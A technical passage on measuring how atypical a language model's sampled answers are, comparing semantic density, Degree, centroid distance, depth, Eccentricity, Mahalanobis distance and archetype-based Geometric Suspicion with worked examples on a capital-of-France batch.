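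This kernel is the Epanechnikov kernel without a constant that depends on the number of dimensions. The Epanechnikov kernel gives zero weight to samples more than a distance of 1 away, but two answers here can never be farther apart than that, so the cutoff has no effect. Semantic density is therefore less local than its name suggests. It is a weighted version of Degree, with p_e + p_n/2 as the similarity function.

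### A worked example

Suppose the target is "Lyon" and beam search returns four references for the question about France's capital. The invented probabilities below add up to 0.6 for Paris, 0.3 for Lyon and 0.1 for Marseille, as in the running example. The target can serve as one of its own references when its probability is available.

| Reference | Probability | Tokens | Weight q | p_n | p_c | d² | Kernel K | q × K |
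|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.13 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Lyon | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.297 |
| Marseille | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The weights add up to 1.47 and the last column to 0.392, so the semantic density of "Lyon" is 0.392/1.47 = 0.27. If the target were "Paris", with kernel values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.07, the result would be 0.73.

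Length normalisation accounts for much of the gap. With the raw probabilities as weights, "Lyon" would get 0.35 and "Paris" 0.62, which is close to their vote shares. Normalisation raises the weight of "The capital is Paris" from 0.13 to 0.60. Removing duplicates adds to the effect, because each extra phrasing of an answer counts as a separate reference. An answer the model can phrase as several different long sentences therefore gains weight over one it always gives as a single word.

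Semantic density is always between 0 and 1, so Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that users can set a fixed threshold for unreliable answers. But an answer unrelated to every reference gets a kernel value of 1/2 for each one, which makes its semantic density 0.5. If the target were "France is in Europe" and the classifier judged it neutral to all four references, it would score well above "Lyon", even though "Lyon" at least answers the question. Degree with entailment as the similarity would give this target 0 if it came from outside the batch.

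*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a variant that removes this half credit. Its references come from ordinary temperature sampling, and its kernel is 1 if a judge considers two answers equivalent and 0 otherwise. The score is then the share of the total weight on answers with the target's meaning. In the example, that is 1.07/1.47 = 0.73 for "Paris" and 0.30/1.47 = 0.20 for "Lyon". The drawback is that partly similar answers, such as "1925" and "the 1920s", no longer get partial credit.

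### What the likelihoods add

Token probabilities reduce the number of answers needed. We would have to sample "Paris" and "Lyon" repeatedly to learn from their frequencies that "Paris" is twice as likely, but we need each answer only once if we have the model's probabilities for them. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that four references were usually enough. However, Lin and colleagues got good results from Degree with only three samples on trivia questions, so the saving may be smaller in practice than in theory.

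Listing distinct answers introduces a different error, because the weights leave out any answers the search didn't find. Suppose a hard question has dozens of possible answers, and the four references are single tokens with probabilities 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. If they all contradict one another, the first gets a semantic density of 0.08/0.20 = 0.40, although the model gives that answer only 8% of the time. Random samples would show the disagreement, since most would fall outside these four.

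Removing duplicates avoids counting the same evidence twice. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compare several ways to assign confidence to a group of equivalent answers. One adds up the length-normalised likelihoods of all the samples in the group, which they note may favour large groups. In the running batch of ten one-word answers, "Paris" would get 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, "Lyon" 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and "Marseille" 0.1. After rescaling, the confidences are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, because a probable answer has a higher likelihood and is also added more times. Averaging within each group brings them back to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

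For long answers, the likelihoods may add little. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the length-normalised probability of its reasoning chain, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The normalised probabilities were so close together that the weights hardly mattered. With raw probabilities, accuracy fell to 59.9%. Raw probabilities magnify small per-token differences, so a few chains can decide the vote. If one 100-token chain has an average probability of 0.90 per token (as a geometric mean) and another has 0.88, their normalised weights are almost equal, but the first chain's raw probability is more than nine times as high.

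Averaging the normalised weights for each answer, instead of adding them up, gave the worst result and reduced accuracy to 22.1%. Averaging ignores the number of votes, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears thirty times. Almost all the useful information in this experiment was in the frequencies. Other weights might do better. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each vote by a separate confidence score for its reasoning, and its method approaches a plain majority vote as those weights become more equal.

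### When the likelihoods mislead

Probabilities are well calibrated if, for instance, answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. Lamb and colleagues note that calibration often gets worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that uses human ratings to shape the model's behaviour. They add that errors in token probabilities may cause errors in the confidence in a meaning. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer, that answer gets a large weight in semantic density, and every similar answer then looks typical.

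Their remedy is to fit one temperature on a set of calibration examples and use it for every token. In tests on three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, this made the confidence scores better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones than fixed temperatures did.

Qiu and Miikkulainen rescale the token probabilities at a fixed temperature of 0.1. If they use the usual formula, token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.999, 0.001 and practically zero, so the semantic density of a one-word answer depends almost entirely on its similarity to the model's most probable answer. Length normalisation weakens this effect for longer answers. A five-token answer with one token at 0.001 and four nearly certain ones has a weight of about 0.25.

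Degree beat semantic density in two of Qiu and Miikkulainen's 28 combinations of model and dataset. They attribute both cases to badly calibrated likelihoods, which Degree doesn't use. But bad calibration also affects independent samples, because they come from the same token probabilities. A model that assigns 0.9 to a wrong answer will give that answer in about nine of ten samples. Degree avoided the likelihoods in this experiment partly because Qiu and Miikkulainen computed it from the beam-search answers, which aren't independent samples.

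That choice probably also put Degree at a disadvantage elsewhere. In the worked example, the four distinct references contain Paris twice and Lyon and Marseille once each. With all-or-nothing similarity, Degree would be 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.25 for both "Lyon" and "Marseille", although the model is three times as likely to generate "Lyon" as "Marseille".

### Models that hide their probabilities

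Semantic density can't be computed in its standard form without token probabilities, and *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that many proprietary models don't make them public. For those models, Qiu and Miikkulainen offer a version that replaces the likelihoods with frequencies. If reference i appears n_i times among n samples, its weight is n_i/n, and the score is

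Σ_i (n_i / n) K_i.

Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "The capital is Paris" once, "Lyon" three times and "Marseille" once. With the kernel values from the table, the score of "Lyon" is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.34. Degree gives the same score with p_e + p_n/2 as the similarity, because summing over the references, each weighted by its share of the samples, is the same as averaging over all ten samples.

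The frequency version needs enough samples for probable answers to repeat, and generating them uses the most compute. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, lists Degree as needing only the generated texts but rates its computing demand as high. Scoring one target against M references adds only M runs of the NLI classifier, or 2M if each pair is tested in both directions.

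*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to predict, from the prompt, a probability density over the embeddings of possible answers, so scoring doesn't require a new batch of samples for each question. A candidate answer's score is the logarithm of the predicted density at its embedding, and a low score marks an unusual answer. Errors in the predicted density can make the score wrong.

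## Scores from distance to the centre of the batch

The scores in the previous section compare the target with the other answers one at a time. Another approach is to find the centre of the batch and measure the target's distance from it. This distance grows as the target becomes more unusual, so it is already an atypicality score.

### Centroid and medoid

If u_1, …, u_n are the embeddings of the answers in the batch, their centroid is the average

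c = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n,

and a target with embedding x gets the score ‖x − c‖. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, use this distance after scaling every embedding to length 1. They embed only the final answer from each response, because whole chains of reasoning share so much text that their embeddings are hard to tell apart.

For the running batch, suppose answers that name the same city have identical embeddings, and embeddings for different cities are at right angles. With one coordinate per city, "Paris" is (1, 0, 0), "Lyon" is (0, 1, 0) and "Marseille" is (0, 0, 1), so the centroid is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The squared distance from the centroid is 0.26 for "Paris", 0.86 for "Lyon" and 1.26 for "Marseille".

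No answer in this batch lies at the centroid, but the medoid is always one of the answers. It is the one with the smallest average squared distance to the batch, in this case "Paris".

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* uses the mean of a predicted density to estimate the centroid without a batch. In over 76% of cases where the language model's low-temperature answer was wrong, this predicted mean was closer to the centroid of 32 samples than that answer was.

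### Why centroid distance ranks answers like average similarity

The squared distance from the target to answer j can be split at the centroid:

‖x − u_j‖² = ‖x − c‖² + 2(x − c) · (c − u_j) + ‖c − u_j‖².

Now average over all n answers. The differences c − u_j add up to zero, so the middle term disappears, which leaves

(1/n) Σ_j ‖x − u_j‖² = ‖x − c‖² + V, where V = (1/n) Σ_j ‖u_j − c‖².

V depends only on the batch, so the mean squared distance and the centroid distance rank all targets identically. The squared distance from "Lyon" is 2 to seven answers and 0 to three, so the mean is 1.4. Subtracting V, which is 0.54, gives the 0.86 found above.

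It also follows that the medoid is the answer nearest the centroid, yet Nguyen and colleagues report different results for the two. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, choosing the answer nearest the centroid gave 65.8% accuracy, and choosing the medoid gave 63.6%. By their definitions, both rules select the same answer except in a tie, so the gap probably comes from the implementation. Using unsquared distances to find the medoid could cause such a gap.

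For embeddings of length 1, ‖x − u_j‖² = 2(1 − cos(x, u_j)). If m(x) is the target's mean cosine similarity to the batch, then

‖x − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2m(x).

Because ‖c‖ is constant within a batch, centroid distance ranks the answers exactly as Degree does with cosine similarity. Any difference between their within-question AUROCs would therefore be a sign of a mistake.

The scores can still differ across questions, because ‖c‖² is the average of m over the whole batch. Suppose two answers to different questions both have a mean cosine of 0.8, but the batch averages are 0.7 and 0.9. Their degree scores are equal, but their squared centroid distances are 0.1 and 0.3, because the first answer is more central than its batch average and the second is less central. Centroid distance therefore partly corrects for how much the batch agrees. This correction could reduce the pooled AUROC if agreement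 is a good sign that a question is easy.

V measures uncertainty for the whole question. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) prove in *Distance Is All You Need* that it equals 1 − ‖c‖² for embeddings of length 1. Their own uncertainty score sums the absolute differences in each coordinate instead of their squares. The identity above doesn't hold for that distance, so it can rank answers differently from mean cosine.

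### Weighting the centre

The centre can also be a weighted average, Σ p_i u_i, with weights that add up to 1. The derivation still works if the mean squared distance uses the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try weights based on frequency, mean cosine similarity and the model's probabilities.

Frequency weights count repetition twice, since a frequent answer has more copies in the batch and each copy has a larger weight. Suppose the batch contains six differently worded correct answers and four identical wrong ones. Each correct answer has a frequency of 1 and each wrong one a frequency of 4, so the wrong answers get 16/22, or 73%, of the weight. Cosine weights pull the centre towards the most tightly grouped answers, whether or not those are correct. Probability weights can move the centre towards a correct minority, but only if the model gives that minority a high probability.

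### Statistical depth

A statistical depth is a function that orders points from the centre of a dataset outwards, with the deepest point in the middle. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the depth of a text x as

D(x) = 2 − (1/n) Σ_j δ(x, u_j),

where δ is a distance between embeddings. They call the deepest text the median.

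They mainly use the cosine distance, δ = 1 − cos(x, u_j). Substituting this into the definition gives

D(x) = 2 − (1 − m(x)) = 1 + m(x).

Depth in this form is the mean cosine similarity plus 1, so it ranks answers as that similarity does, even across questions. Within a batch, it also ranks them by closeness to the centroid if the embeddings have length 1. In the running example, the depths are 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1.

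The other option is the chord distance, δ = √(2(1 − cos(x, u_j))), which is the straight-line distance between two embeddings of length 1. A few distant answers influence the average less than they would if the distance were squared, which can change the ranking.

Seegmiller and Preum designed depth for large collections of texts, such as a set of human-written sentences and a synthetic imitation of it. To compare two collections, they convert each text's depth into a rank, the fraction of texts that are no deeper than it. In the running batch, the rank would be 1 for "Paris", 0.4 for "Lyon" and 0.1 for "Marseille". They recommend sampling 500 texts from each collection, far more than the 10 or 20 answers in a typical batch.

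### Eccentricity

An NLI classifier gives similarities between answers but no coordinates, so there is nothing to average into a centroid. Lin and colleagues get around this by constructing coordinates from the table of similarities W. Their Eccentricity score takes these steps:

1. Add up each row of W, as for Degree, and put the sums D_jj on the diagonal of a matrix D that is zero elsewhere.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
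3. Find the eigenvectors of L, which are the vectors that L only rescales. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues. Keep the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a cutoff.
4. Each eigenvector has one entry per answer. Use the j-th entries of the k eigenvectors as the coordinates v_j of answer j.
5. Subtract the average of all the coordinates from v_j.
6. Take the length of the result. This is the Eccentricity of answer j.

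The small eigenvalues matter because of what L measures. For any vector f with one entry per answer,

fᵀLf = ½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i/√D_ii − f_j/√D_jj)².

This is small when similar answers have similar entries, after adjusting for their row sums. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues therefore tend to place similar answers close together.

The result is easy to calculate when the clusters are fully separate, with similarity 1 inside each cluster and 0 between clusters. L then has one eigenvalue of 0 for each cluster, and all its other eigenvalues are 1. The eigenvector for a cluster of size s has the entry 1/√s for each answer in the cluster and 0 for the rest. Suppose we keep all of these cluster eigenvectors. The squared distance of an answer from the average then has three parts:

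- The answer's only nonzero coordinate is 1/√s, so its squared length is 1/s.
- The average coordinate for a cluster of size t is √t/n. Squaring these and adding them over all clusters gives 1/n, because the cluster sizes add up to n.
- The product of the answer's coordinates with the average is (1/√s)(√s/n) = 1/n, and the squared distance subtracts this twice.

The squared Eccentricity is therefore 1/s + 1/n − 2/n = 1/s − 1/n. In the running batch, this is 0.067 for "Paris", 0.233 for "Lyon" and 0.9 for "Marseille".

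For a fixed batch size, this formula depends only on the vote share, so eccentricity ranks answers exactly as vote share does, both within and across questions. Unlike centroid distance, eccentricity doesn't depend on how the other answers are divided among themselves.

With graded similarities, the cutoff can change the ranking. Suppose one answer in a batch of four has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, and the other three have a similarity of 0.6 to one another. The first answer is the most typical, with a Degree of 0.85 against 0.75 for the others. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.97, so a cutoff of 0.8 keeps only the first eigenvector, whose entries are proportional to √D_jj. The entries are 0.52 for the first answer and 0.49 for the others, with an average of 0.50. The first answer is therefore farthest from the average, with an Eccentricity of 0.024 against 0.008.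 A cutoff of 0.9 keeps two more eigenvectors and raises the Eccentricity of the other three to 0.82, so the first answer is correctly ranked as the most typical.

Lin and colleagues choose one cutoff from six values between 0.4 and 0.9 and use it for every question in an experiment. So a batch like this one could be ranked backwards even if the cutoff works well on average.

### Why Mahalanobis distance fails on a small batch

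Mahalanobis distance is a standard tool for detecting outliers. It measures distance from the mean relative to how much the data vary in that direction. With one variable, it is |x − mean| divided by the standard deviation. With several, its square is

d² = (x − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − c),

where S is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

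Mahalanobis distance works well when there is plenty of data. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tried to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones by their distance from the mean of the safe texts. Ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944.

But a batch may have only 20 answers, while even a small encoder can produce embeddings with 384 coordinates. Twenty points vary in at most 19 dimensions, so S has no inverse. The usual solution is to use the pseudo-inverse S⁺, which inverts S only in the directions where the batch varies. However, the distances it gives are useless for ranking distinct answers.

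To see why, put the centred embeddings u_j − c in the rows of a table X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The squared distances of the n answers are the diagonal entries of

X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) X (XᵀX)⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) P,

where P is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Every column adds up to zero because of the centring. If the answers vary in n − 1 dimensions, the columns span all the vectors that add up to zero. P is then the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector, whatever the embeddings were, and all its diagonal entries are 1 − 1/n. So every answer has

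d² = (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

With n = 20, this is 18.05 for every answer, however unusual. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove this result and illustrate it with three points. The transformation makes any triangle equilateral, so all three corners are equally far from the centre.

The proof assumes that no two answers have the same embedding, which is often false for short answers. If s answers coincide and the distinct embeddings vary in as many dimensions as possible, the same argument gives d² = (n − 1)(1/s − 1/n). This is the squared Eccentricity of fully separate clusters, multiplied by n − 1. The values for the running batch are 0.6, 2.1 and 8.1, a sensible order. But only exact repetition lowers the distance. If one of the six "Paris" answers were "It's Paris", its squared distance would be 8.1, the same as for "Marseille", no matter how close its embedding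 was to that of "Paris".

A target from outside the batch can get a different value from the others, but the pseudo-inverse ignores any direction in which the batch doesn't vary. A target that differs from the centroid only in such a direction has a distance of 0.

### Shrinkage and fewer dimensions

Shrinkage makes S invertible by adjusting its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its main directions. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) notes that this can greatly reduce the effect of noise in high dimensions. A simple version adds a constant α to each eigenvalue λ_k, so that

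d² = Σ_k a_k² / (λ_k + α),

where a_k is the target's offset from the centroid in direction k. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) discusses a related approach, Tikhonov regularisation.

If α is close to 0, all distinct answers in the batch again get almost the same distance. If α is very large, the denominators are nearly equal, so the ranking is the same as with ordinary centroid distance. Any benefit must come from values in between, and a batch of 20 provides little information for choosing one. It is probably better to choose α once, using labelled answers to many questions.

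Reducing the number of dimensions also helps, but only if the reduction is large. In p dimensions, the average squared distance in the batch is (n − 1)p/n, and no answer's squared distance can exceed (n − 1)²/n. With 20 answers and the 15 dimensions that Phillips and colleagues keep for their density score, the average would be 14.25 and the maximum 18.05, so even an extreme outlier could hardly stand out. With three dimensions, the average falls to 2.85 and the maximum stays the same. However, the discarded dimensions may include the one that separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

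More elaborate outlier detectors can also be unreliable with so little data. Pires and Branco tested five methods on simulated groups of 40 observations with 2,000 variables, drawn from a normal distribution. Each method should have flagged about one observation per group, but the median number flagged ranged from 2 to 17, depending on the method. With only five variables, four of the methods came closer to the expected rate.

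*Median Radial Function* (2026) proposes a measure of distance from the centre that doesn't use the covariance, so it remains defined even when there are more variables than observations. The paper cautions that this doesn't guarantee better discrimination.

### When the centre lies between two clusters

The centroid can be a poor summary when the batch has two large clusters, because it may lie between them. An answer that belongs to neither cluster can then be the closest to the centroid.

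Suppose a new batch contains five "Paris", four "Lyon" and one "Paris or Lyon". The embeddings of "Paris" and "Lyon" are at right angles, and the embedding of "Paris or Lyon" is at 45 degrees to each. The table shows the scores when Eccentricity takes cosine similarity as its input and keeps both clusters' eigenvectors.

| Score | Paris (5 answers) | Lyon (4 answers) | Paris or Lyon (1 answer) | Most typical |
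|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Paris |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.74 | Paris or Lyon |
| Distance to centroid | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.27 | Paris or Lyon |
| Eccentricity | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.06 | Paris or Lyon |
| Depth with chord distance | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.31 | Paris |
| Mean distance to 3 nearest neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | Paris and Lyon tie |

The hedged answer appears once in ten samples, yet it is the most typical by mean cosine similarity, centroid distance and Eccentricity. Much of the problem comes from squaring the distances, which makes the large distance of 1.41 between "Paris" and each "Lyon" count more than the moderate distances of the hedged answer. Chord depth doesn't square them, so it ranks "Paris" first. This only partly solves the problem, because chord depth would also rank the hedged answer first in a batch of four "Paris", four "Lyon"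 and two "Paris or Lyon".

The scores also depend on the similarity function. If it assigned "Paris or Lyon" zero similarity to both "Paris" and "Lyon", the hedged answer would be a cluster of one, and its squared Eccentricity would be 0.9, the highest in the batch.

When no answer lies between the two clusters, the centroid is closer to the larger one. In their 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance that it falls on the side of a cluster with k of the n answers:

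1 − exp(−nΔ²/2), where Δ = ρ sin(θ/2)(2k − n)/n.

Here θ is the angle between the clusters' mean directions, ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how tight each cluster is, and the bound applies when k is more than half of n. For ten answers split seven to three, with a right angle between the clusters and ρ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a chance of only 28%. The true chance is probably much higher, but the bound is too loose to be useful for batches of ordinary size. It also doesn't cover hedged answers, since it assumes every answer belongs to one of the two clusters.

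A correct answer can be closest to the centroid even when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers are scattered. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a physics question with seven answers, where three were correct and the four wrong ones fell into three groups. The answer closest to the centroid was correct, at a cosine distance of 0.50, while the wrong answers were all at least 0.61 away.

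The extreme case is two equally large clusters that point in opposite directions. Their embeddings cancel out, so the centroid is at the origin and every embedding of length 1 is at distance 1 from it. Even an answer unlike anything in the batch would score no higher than the rest. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar objection to measuring anomalies by distance from the mean, with the example of a point on a sphere. Full cancellation should be rare for answers to the same question, because even true and false answers had average cosine similarities of at least 0.72 in Marín's tests.

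Using several centres can avoid a misleading common centre. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) divides the batch into clusters and finds a medoid for each. It uses the medoids to compute a question-level uncertainty, but an answer's distance to the medoid of its own cluster could also serve as an atypicality score. The score would also have to account for cluster size, because distance alone would fail for isolated answers. In the running batch, "Marseille" is the only member of its cluster, so it is its own medoid and its distance is 0.

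## Scores from extreme points, and combining scores by rank

Archetypal analysis finds a few extreme points in a batch, rather than its centre, and describes each answer as a mixture of them. Phillips and colleagues compute an atypicality score from these mixtures, then combine it with nearest-neighbour distance and centroid distance into a single score called Geometric Suspicion.

### Archetypal analysis

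Cutler and Breiman introduced the method in *Archetypal Analysis* (1994). One of their examples used six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, collected to help design face masks. They looked for a few "pure types" of head that could be mixed to approximate every soldier's head.

For a batch with embeddings x_1, …, x_n, the method looks for K archetypes z_1, …, z_K. Each archetype is a weighted average of answers,

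z_k = Σ_j b_kj x_j,

and a weighted average of archetypes approximates each answer,

x_i ≈ Σ_k a_ik z_k.

No weight can be negative, and the weights in each average add up to 1. Subject to those rules, the method chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error,

Σ_i ‖x_i − Σ_k a_ik z_k‖².

With K = 1, the best archetype is the centroid. With more, the archetypes move out to the boundary of the convex hull, because this enlarges the region that their mixtures can reach. The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing every answer. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with clustering, which represents the data by typical points instead of extreme ones.

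The usual algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for each answer with the archetypes held fixed and improving the archetypes with those weights held fixed. Neither step increases the error, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Cutler and Breiman ran it from 500 random starting points on each of three datasets. No run stopped at a worse solution with two archetypes, but 45% to 76% of runs did with five, depending on the dataset.

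### Usage rarity

Phillips and colleagues apply the method to the same 15-dimensional embeddings they use for their density score, with 16 archetypes for a batch of 20 answers. Their question-level uncertainty is the logarithm of the volume of the archetypes' convex hull.

For a single answer, they measure how much its mixture relies on archetypes that the rest of the batch seldom uses. The average use of archetype k is

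ā_k = (1/n) Σ_j a_jk,

and the usage rarity of answer i is

U(i) = Σ_k a_ik (1 − ā_k).

Suppose the running batch has one archetype for each city. Every answer then puts all its weight on its own city's archetype, so the average uses are 0.6 for Paris, 0.3 for Lyon and 0.1 for Marseille. The usage rarities are 0.4 for "Paris", 0.7 for "Lyon" and 0.9 for "Marseille", each equal to 1 minus that answer's vote share.

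Usage rarity is closely related to Degree even when the answers are mixtures. Since an answer's weights add up to 1, the formula can be rearranged to

U(i) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_j (Σ_k a_ik a_jk).

The expression in brackets is large when answers i and j use the same archetypes, so it works as a similarity function. Usage rarity is therefore 1 minus Degree, with similarity measured on the mixture weights instead of the embeddings or the text. However, an answer split evenly between two archetypes has a similarity of only 0.5 to an exact copy of itself.

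This similarity function does help with hedged answers. The usage rarity of a mixture is the weighted average of the rarities of its archetypes, so a mixture can't score as more typical than the most heavily used archetype. In the batch of five "Paris", four "Lyon" and one "Paris or Lyon", the hedged answer was the closest to the centroid. If the archetypes are "Paris" and "Lyon", the hedged answer is half of each, and the average uses are 0.55 and 0.45. "Paris" is now the most typical answer, with a usage rarity of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the hedged answer and 0.55 for "Lyon".

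### Too few archetypes, or too many

The result depends on K. If a third archetype represents only the hedged answer, that answer's usage rarity rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and it becomes the most unusual answer in the batch instead of the second most typical.

There is no firm rule for choosing K. According to *Subarchetypal Analysis* (2026), researchers use expert judgement or, more often, an elbow criterion, which picks the K at which the error stops falling quickly. Cutler and Breiman point out that increasing K can move the existing archetypes as well as add a new one.

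With too few archetypes, a rare answer may not get its own. Suppose the running batch has only two archetypes, at "Paris" and "Lyon". The closest mixture to "Marseille" is half of each, which gives usage rarities of 0.35 for "Paris", 0.50 for "Marseille" and 0.65 for "Lyon". "Marseille" is the rarest answer in the batch, but it scores as more typical than "Lyon". Usage rarity ignores how poorly the mixture approximates "Marseille".

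A more extreme answer would probably get its own archetype, because its squared error would otherwise be large. Eugster and Leisch (2010), in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis*, warn that one outlier can break down the whole solution. This is less of a problem when the aim is to find outliers, but if K is small, using an archetype on one strange answer leaves fewer for the others.

Having too many archetypes can make a common answer look rare when the batch contains duplicates. The running batch has only three distinct answers, so three archetypes reproduce it perfectly and any others are redundant. If three archetypes are all at "Paris" and each "Paris" answer splits its weight evenly over them, each has an average use of 0.2. The usage rarity of "Paris" is then 0.8, higher than the 0.7 for "Lyon". If all the "Paris" answers used only one of the three, it would be 0.4. Both solutions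 have zero error, so the method does not favour the second, more sensible one. The even split violates one of the conditions that Alcacer and colleagues give for a unique solution, which is that every archetype has at least one observation that uses it alone.

With 16 archetypes and 20 samples, duplicates like these are likely whenever the model gives short answers. But when all 20 answers are different, 16 of them can serve as their own archetypes. Each of these has a usage rarity of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 if no other answer uses its archetype, so the 16 scores differ only because of how the other four answers are built from the archetypes. Mahalanobis distance failed similarly on a small batch, giving every distinct answer the same score.

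### Geometric Suspicion

Nearest-neighbour distance L, centroid distance D and usage rarity U have different scales, so adding them up would require choosing weights. Geometric Suspicion avoids this by using only the rank of each answer on each measure. It has three steps:

1. Calculate L, D and U for every answer in the batch. Larger values are more suspicious for all three.
2. For each measure, count the answers whose value is at least as large as that of answer i, including answer i itself. Convert the count to p = (1 + count)/(n + 1).
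3. Combine the three results as S(i) = −2 (ln p_L + ln p_D + ln p_U).

A p-value is normally the chance of seeing something at least as extreme as the observation if nothing unusual is going on. Here it measures how high an answer ranks within its own batch. Small p-values make S large, so a larger S indicates a more suspicious answer. Phillips and colleagues replace the model's default answer with the sampled answer that has the smallest S.

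The table works through the running batch, with five nearest neighbours and embeddings of different cities at right angles.

| | Paris (6 answers) | Lyon (3 answers) | Marseille (1 answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance L | 0 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| Centroid distance D | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Usage rarity U | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Answers at least as unusual | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| p-value on each measure | 11/11 = 1 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
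| Geometric Suspicion S | 0 | 4.7 | 10.2 |

All three measures give the same order in this batch, so combining them doesn't change it. Combining them matters when they disagree, as in the batch with the hedged answer. The next table uses three nearest neighbours and archetypes at "Paris" and "Lyon".

| | Paris (5 answers) | Lyon (4 answers) | Paris or Lyon (1 answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value for L | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
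| p-value for D | 0.91 | 0.45 | 1 |
| p-value for U | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Geometric Suspicion S | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Geometric Suspicion selects "Paris" by a clear margin, which neither centroid distance nor nearest-neighbour distance did alone.

Because of the logarithm, one very bad rank counts for more than several mediocre ones, so the score favours answers that do reasonably well on every measure. In a batch of 20, an answer that is the most isolated but the most typical on the other two measures gets S = 4.7. An answer with a p-value of 10/21 on all three measures gets 4.5, even though its average p-value is lower.

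### Why the sum can't serve as a significance test

The formula for S comes from Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values from several tests. As *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) explains, the method originally assumed independent p-values, in which case the sum has a chi-squared reference distribution with two degrees of freedom per p-value. Three p-values give six degrees of freedom, so the sum should exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time by chance.

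This threshold is not valid for Geometric Suspicion, because all three p-values describe the same answer in the same batch. An isolated answer tends to be far from the centroid and to rely on unusual archetypes, so its ranks usually rise together, and in the running batch they are identical. Each measure separately gives "Marseille" a p-value of 0.18, but the chi-squared distribution would give its combined score a probability of about 0.12, because Fisher's method counts the same evidence three times. If the ranks always agreed, about 12% of ordinary answers in very large batches would exceed the 5% threshold.

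*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that Fisher's test can also fail for rank-based p-values when several new observations share one reference sample. Sharing the sample makes the p-values dependent across observations rather than across measures of one observation, but both kinds of dependence come from reusing data.

The p-values are coarse. The count includes the answer being scored, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/(n + 1). With 20 answers, that is 2/21, or about 0.095, so even an answer very different from the other nineteen can't reach the conventional 5% level on any one measure. Reaching it takes at least 39 answers. For the same reason, S can't exceed 14.1 in a batch of 20.

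Phillips and colleagues don't claim that S is a calibrated p-value. The version that Phillips and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 also gives a bound that holds however the three measures depend on each other. For an answer drawn in the same way as the rest of the batch, the chance that S is at least s is no more than

3 exp(−s/6).

The bound is valid but too weak to be useful with 20 answers. For an observed score, it equals three times the geometric mean of the three p-values, so its smallest possible value is 3 × 2/21 = 0.29. A batch would need at least 119 answers to reach 0.05. In practice, S is only useful for ranking the answers in a batch.

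### What ranks leave out

A rank doesn't show how large a difference is. Suppose nine answers in a batch are "Paris", with identical embeddings, and the tenth is "It's Paris". All ten are correct and mean the same thing, but the tenth has a slightly different embedding, so it ranks as the most unusual on L and D. If it also has an archetype to itself, it ranks as the most unusual on U too. Its Geometric Suspicion is then 10.2, the same as for "Marseille" in the running batch. Degree with a good similarity function would give all ten answers a confidence near 1.

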